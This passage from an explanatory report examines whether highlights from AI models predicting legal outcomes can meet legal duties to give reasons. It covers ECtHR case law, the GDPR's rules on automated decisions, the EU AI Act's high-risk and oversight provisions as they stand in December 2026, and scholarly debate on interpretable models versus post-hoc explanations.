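The explanation would need to include a legal rule. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with correspondence if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Campbell v. United Kingdom* (1992), the ECtHR held that prison staff may open a lawyer's letter to a prisoner only if they have reasonable cause to believe it contains something illicit that normal checks have missed. The six sentences include neither the Article 8 test nor the rule from *Campbell*.

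The court might also have to weigh competing interests. If the governor had suspected that the envelope contained drugs, the court would weigh that suspicion against the prisoner's need for confidential legal advice. The classifier's probability falls by 0.20 when sentence 6 is removed, but this number doesn't measure how strong a justification the court would have required.

The court must also address the losing side's case in its judgment. Suppose the government argued at the hearing that staff opened the envelope but never read the letter, and so did not interfere with the prisoner's correspondence. The court has to accept or reject that argument. The argument was not in the classifier's input, and highlighting parts of that input can't provide a response to it.

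### The duty to give reasons

The ECtHR treats reasoned judgments as part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a Spanish appeal court had ended a tenant's lease without addressing the tenant's argument that the landlord had sued too late. The ECtHR accepted that courts need not answer every argument in detail. But this argument would have decided the case if it was correct, so the appeal court's failure to address it violated Article 6. Even an accurate highlight of the facts could have left the tenant's argument unanswered.

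In the United States, the Supreme Court described a similar duty for officials in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City's welfare payments. An official who stops someone's benefits should "state the reasons for his determination and indicate the evidence he relied on", though this need not be a full legal opinion. A highlight may not fulfil the second half of that duty, because it indicates the evidence the model responded to, and the official may have relied on something else. If the official copied the model's label, the highlight may come closer to showing the basis of the decision, but then the official has no independent reasons to state.

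In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) notes that adjudicators have an institutional obligation to justify each decision, even when a tool helped them reach it.

Under the 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, but they generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. A party might therefore never learn that a judge had consulted a predicted outcome, let alone see the text highlighted to explain it. A rule that California's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025 requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy on it. The policy must tell staff to take reasonable steps to verify AI output, and must require disclosure when a work given to the public consists entirely of such output. Quotations linked to the original page, like those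 in the Default Assistant, would help staff verify the output, but they wouldn't show a party how much it had influenced the result.

### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

European law goes further when decisions are automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

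The leading judgment on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and withheld further details, citing trade secrecy. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because it indicated that CK had very good credit, while the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

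The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. Its reasoning was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand why it was made. The ruling has several parts:

- The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. The complexity of the system is no excuse.
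- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation does not meet this standard.
- For profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.
- An organisation that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access in all such cases.

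"Actually applied" amounts to a requirement of faithfulness, so a highlight that misrepresented the model would not meet that requirement, even if lawyers found it convincing. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was easy to understand, but the Court still required the company to explain the profiling that had produced the refusal.

A faithful highlight could help show which data mattered, and the GDPR's preamble mentions visualisation as a way of presenting information clearly. But the highlight would leave out much of the procedure, such as where the data came from, which pages the software retrieved, and what probability led to a refusal.

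The Court's suggestion about different data is closer to the experiments that change a case than to a ranking of sentences. In the letter case, suppose the classifier outputs "violation" above a probability of 0.50. Sentence 6 has the highest leave-one-out score, but removing it leaves the probability at 0.70 and the label unchanged. Removing sentences 2 and 3 together lowers the probability to 0.35 and reverses the label. Highlighting only sentence 6 would suggest the wrong change. To find a change that reverses the label, someone would have to run the model on altered texts and report the results.

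The procedure for trade secrets may make such tests possible. A company could withhold its model from an applicant, but a court or regulator that received the disputed information might be able to check whether a highlight was accurate. The judgment doesn't require such tests, and a regulator would need the expertise to run them.

The GDPR also lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, so they can check whether it is correct. The Court treated this access as separate from the explanation. Highlights alone may not be enough to check the data, because a mistake may be in an unmarked passage, such as one that omits a payment the model should have considered.

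These rules have limited reach in court. They protect individuals, so they don't generally help a company whose contract a model has misread. National law can also restrict them to protect judicial proceedings. Above all, Article 22 concerns decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it doesn't cover a judge who considers a prediction and then decides independently. However, in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A similar argument might apply to a court official who approved almost every recommendation without checking it, but the case did not concern courts.

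### Which court tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies even to systems that are not fully automated. Point 8(a) of its Annex III lists systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts. These systems are "high-risk", so their developers and users must meet extra requirements. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, cites possible bias, errors and opacity as reasons for including them. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, considers predictive decision support in criminal courts a clear example of a high-risk system.

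Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. A provider can claim an exemption for tasks such as narrow procedural work, preparation for an assessment, or improving work that a person has already completed, but not if the system profiles people. The Commission also assesses linked components together, so a developer can't avoid the rules by separating the highlighter from the predictor.

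The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for the Act, gives examples that show where highlights might fall:

| Tool used by a court | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Searches case evidence and gives references to passages | Not high-risk |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Not high-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt |
| Sorts claims and also recommends whether they are admissible | High-risk |
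| Finds precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Drafts the reasoning and decision | High-risk |

Two kinds of system could therefore produce the same yellow highlighting. A tool that marks every mention of "consent" in a prisoner's file is probably a search tool, but one that marks the passages supporting "violation" has evaluated the facts. If a European court used something like the Default Assistant, its "Satisfied" labels would probably make it high-risk, because the tool applies legal requirements to the file when it assigns them. It might not be high-risk if it only supplied quotations.

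The guidelines are not binding, and they leave out many users of legal prediction. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that lawyers' own tools fall outside point 8(a) because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The point would not cover a lawyer's use of a prediction to decide whether to settle.

### Oversight and the right to an explanation

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* sets out the human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. A system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

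A highlight could be one of the "interpretation tools" that Article 14 mentions. It could help a judge find the log entry and notice that the model had misread it. But a highlight can't show how often the model is wrong in similar cases, or whether it has ignored a page, so the judge would also need test results and instructions. A convincing highlight might work against Article 14 if it made judges rely too much on the model, which the trials in the previous section don't rule out.

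According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can request an explanation if an organisation bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly adds protection when a human makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply.

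A highlight could provide a small part of the first explanation. In the letter case, a court might explain that a classifier predicted a violation with a probability of 0.90, that the prediction depended mainly on the reports of the opened letter and the missing justification, and that the judge read the prediction before drafting the judgment. Only the second point comes from the highlight. No analysis of the classifier can reveal whether the judge changed their mind after reading the prediction.

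The main elements of the decision are the court's findings and legal reasons, which highlighting can't provide. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge decisions effectively. A list of influential sentences would rarely be enough for an appeal, since an appellant usually has to show that the court got the facts or the law wrong.

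### Which rules apply in December 2026

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Position |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force |
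| AI Act, staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | In force since 2 February 2025, since amended |
| AI Act, classification and oversight of court systems (Articles 6 and 14) | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, right to an explanation (Article 86) | General start date of 2 August 2026, but practical effect unclear |
| AI Act, older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

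The amending regulation doesn't settle whether people can already request explanations under Article 86. The article isn't postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. A court could hold that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027, which seems the more natural reading. But one could also argue that Annex III already identifies the systems, so people can request explanations now.

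Courts that already use a system may have even more time to comply. The Act will apply to a high-risk system introduced before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This limit covers the whole Act, so it appears to delay Article 86 for these older systems too.

The duty on staff AI literacy already applies to legal AI systems whatever their level of risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the 2026 amendment weakened this duty, so organisations must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A highlight can't fulfil this duty, but training could teach staff not to mistake a highlight for a legal reason.

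The amending regulation does not change the GDPR. The Commission separately proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on the text quoted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should check whether it has since changed.

### The case for models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of them.

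Rudin also argues that knowing which part of an input a model used doesn't reveal how the model used it. In one example, an image classifier's highlighted evidence that a picture showed a husky looked almost the same as its evidence for a flute. The legal equivalent would be a tool that highlighted the missing justification in the letter case whether it was explaining "violation" or "no violation".

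Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, interpretable models are often no less accurate than other models when the data has meaningful features. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in US criminal courts. But the facts of a human rights case don't come as a short list of features, so the example is little evidence that an interpretable model could match a large language model on them.

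Branting proposes using two models to bring legal prediction closer to this ideal. The first reads the text and identifies legally relevant facts, and the second predicts the outcome from those facts alone. For disputes over internet domain names, the first model looked for 46 factual features, such as whether the domain name contained the complainant's whole trademark. Lawyers can connect this feature to the legal test of whether the name is confusingly similar to the trademark.

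For the letter case, the first stage might output "lawyer's letter opened: yes", "consent: no" and "justification: no". The second would apply a visible rule to those answers. If the government did have a justification, its lawyer could point to the wrong answer and show that correcting it changed the result. The first stage might still be an opaque classifier, but people can check its answers against the file. Select-then-predict models provide less, because they restrict the text without showing how the predictor uses it.

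But someone has to choose the features, and the system can't respond to a fact nobody anticipated. It also doesn't weigh an unusual argument or decide whether the rule should change. Branting acknowledges a lack of research on what people without lawyers need from explanations, so the claim that they would find this design more useful needs testing.

### Misleading explanations and due process

Branting warns that post-hoc methods such as LIME may raise due process issues by misleading people about the basis of a prediction or decision. Due process is the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which includes a real chance to answer the case against you.

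A misleading highlight can make an appeal less useful than it would be with no explanation. Suppose an agency denies a claim after a model predicts that it will fail. The highlight marks a passage about a missing medical report, but the prediction depended on the claimant's postcode. The claimant spends the appeal obtaining the report and never challenges the use of the postcode. With no explanation, the claimant might have asked for the model's inputs or demanded that an official decide the claim again.

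This argument is strongest when the agency follows the model. If an official reviewed the claim independently and denied it because the report was missing, the highlight would misrepresent the model but not the official's decision. Branting cites no case where a court found a due process violation on this ground, and acknowledges earlier work that favoured post-hoc explanations for dividing property after a divorce. The warning is therefore a reason to test explanations before an agency gives them to parties, but it doesn't establish that US law prohibits them.

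### Explaining the decision instead of the machine

The sociologist Elena Esposito questions whether people need to understand the machine's internal process. In *Transparency versus explanation* (2021), she points out that human explanations don't reveal the speaker's neural connections or thought processes. People explain themselves by restating things in terms the listener understands. Algorithms could do the same without disclosing how they work.

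This view fits much of legal practice. A judge might first lean towards the prisoner because the governor's tone was arrogant, then write a judgment based entirely on *Campbell*. An appeal court would examine the legal argument, not what first swayed the judge. Similarly, if a judge consults a model as they would a colleague, then writes sound reasons that answer both parties, a map of the model's activations would add little.

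Esposito also warns against too much precision. Legal argument depends on ambiguity, because parties must be able to read the same words differently and courts to revise their interpretations. An explanation that assigned each fact an exact contribution could limit this freedom and make decisions harder to contest. For example, a score of 0.20 for the missing justification might look like a finding about its legal weight.

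But the cause of a decision sometimes matters in law. A judge's financial interest in a case remains a problem even if the judge writes good reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave, so its lawyers can't later defend it on better ones. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also requires an explanation of what the organisation actually did, though the EU Court of Justice accepted Esposito's general point that a full account of the algorithm would not help most people.

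Good reasons may also be too easy to produce. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman discuss a 2024 study by Liu and Li of judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided on an outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. Liu and Li warned that judges could easily overlook errors in the model's reasoning because it always supported their initial decision. Writing reasons traditionally tests a decision, since a judge who tries to justify it may find that it "won't write". A model that can justify either outcome weakens that test.

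### Highlights as aids to checking and contesting

A third position accepts post-hoc highlights without treating them as legal reasons. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman favour interfaces that help people notice a model's mistakes and recover from them. One design keeps the whole document and changes only its appearance to make important passages stand out. Readers therefore still have the evidence they need to discover a wrong highlight, a protection they would lose if a summary replaced the document.

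On this view, a highlight can be useful even if it explains the model imperfectly. A court clerk can check a marked payment date in seconds, and a lawyer can use an odd highlight as a reason to investigate bias. Replacing every language model with an interpretable one could take years, while courts and law firms can add links to original passages to the tools they already use. The default-judgment trial supports this view for finding facts, but in the contract trial highlights helped little with judging a prediction.

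Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman also recommend showing several outputs side by side, because a single answer can anchor a judge's thinking and hides how much the model's answers vary. In the letter case, an interface might show that the model predicted a violation in seven runs out of ten and cited different facts each time. This would warn the judge better than a single highlight, but the judge would still need the time and inclination to investigate.

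### Where the positions part

Rudin and the supporters of highlights disagree partly about what developers can build. A useful test would compare the accuracy of a two-stage system and a large language model on the same recent cases, counting the first stage's mistakes in identifying facts. If the two-stage system did equally well, it would be hard to justify using an opaque model in court. If it did much worse, a court would have to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a visible rule. Publishing how often highlights fail ablation tests would show the court the risk of choosing the opaque model.

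Esposito's position depends more on how judges behave. It is persuasive if judges form their own view, but weaker if the prediction decides the case and the written reasons conceal this. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same mock case with different predictions, then checking whether the outcome changes and whether the judgments mention the prediction's influence. If judges ruled differently but gave equally respectable reasons, explaining only the decision would hide the prediction's influence, which the parties need to know about.

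The trial of faithful and unfaithful highlights proposed in the previous section could also test Branting's warning if the participants were claimants contesting a denial caused by a known error. If claimants shown misleading highlights found the error less often than those shown none, a court would have evidence that a bad explanation can damage a hearing more than no explanation at all. If they found it just as often because they read the whole file anyway, the case for allowing imperfect highlights would be stronger.
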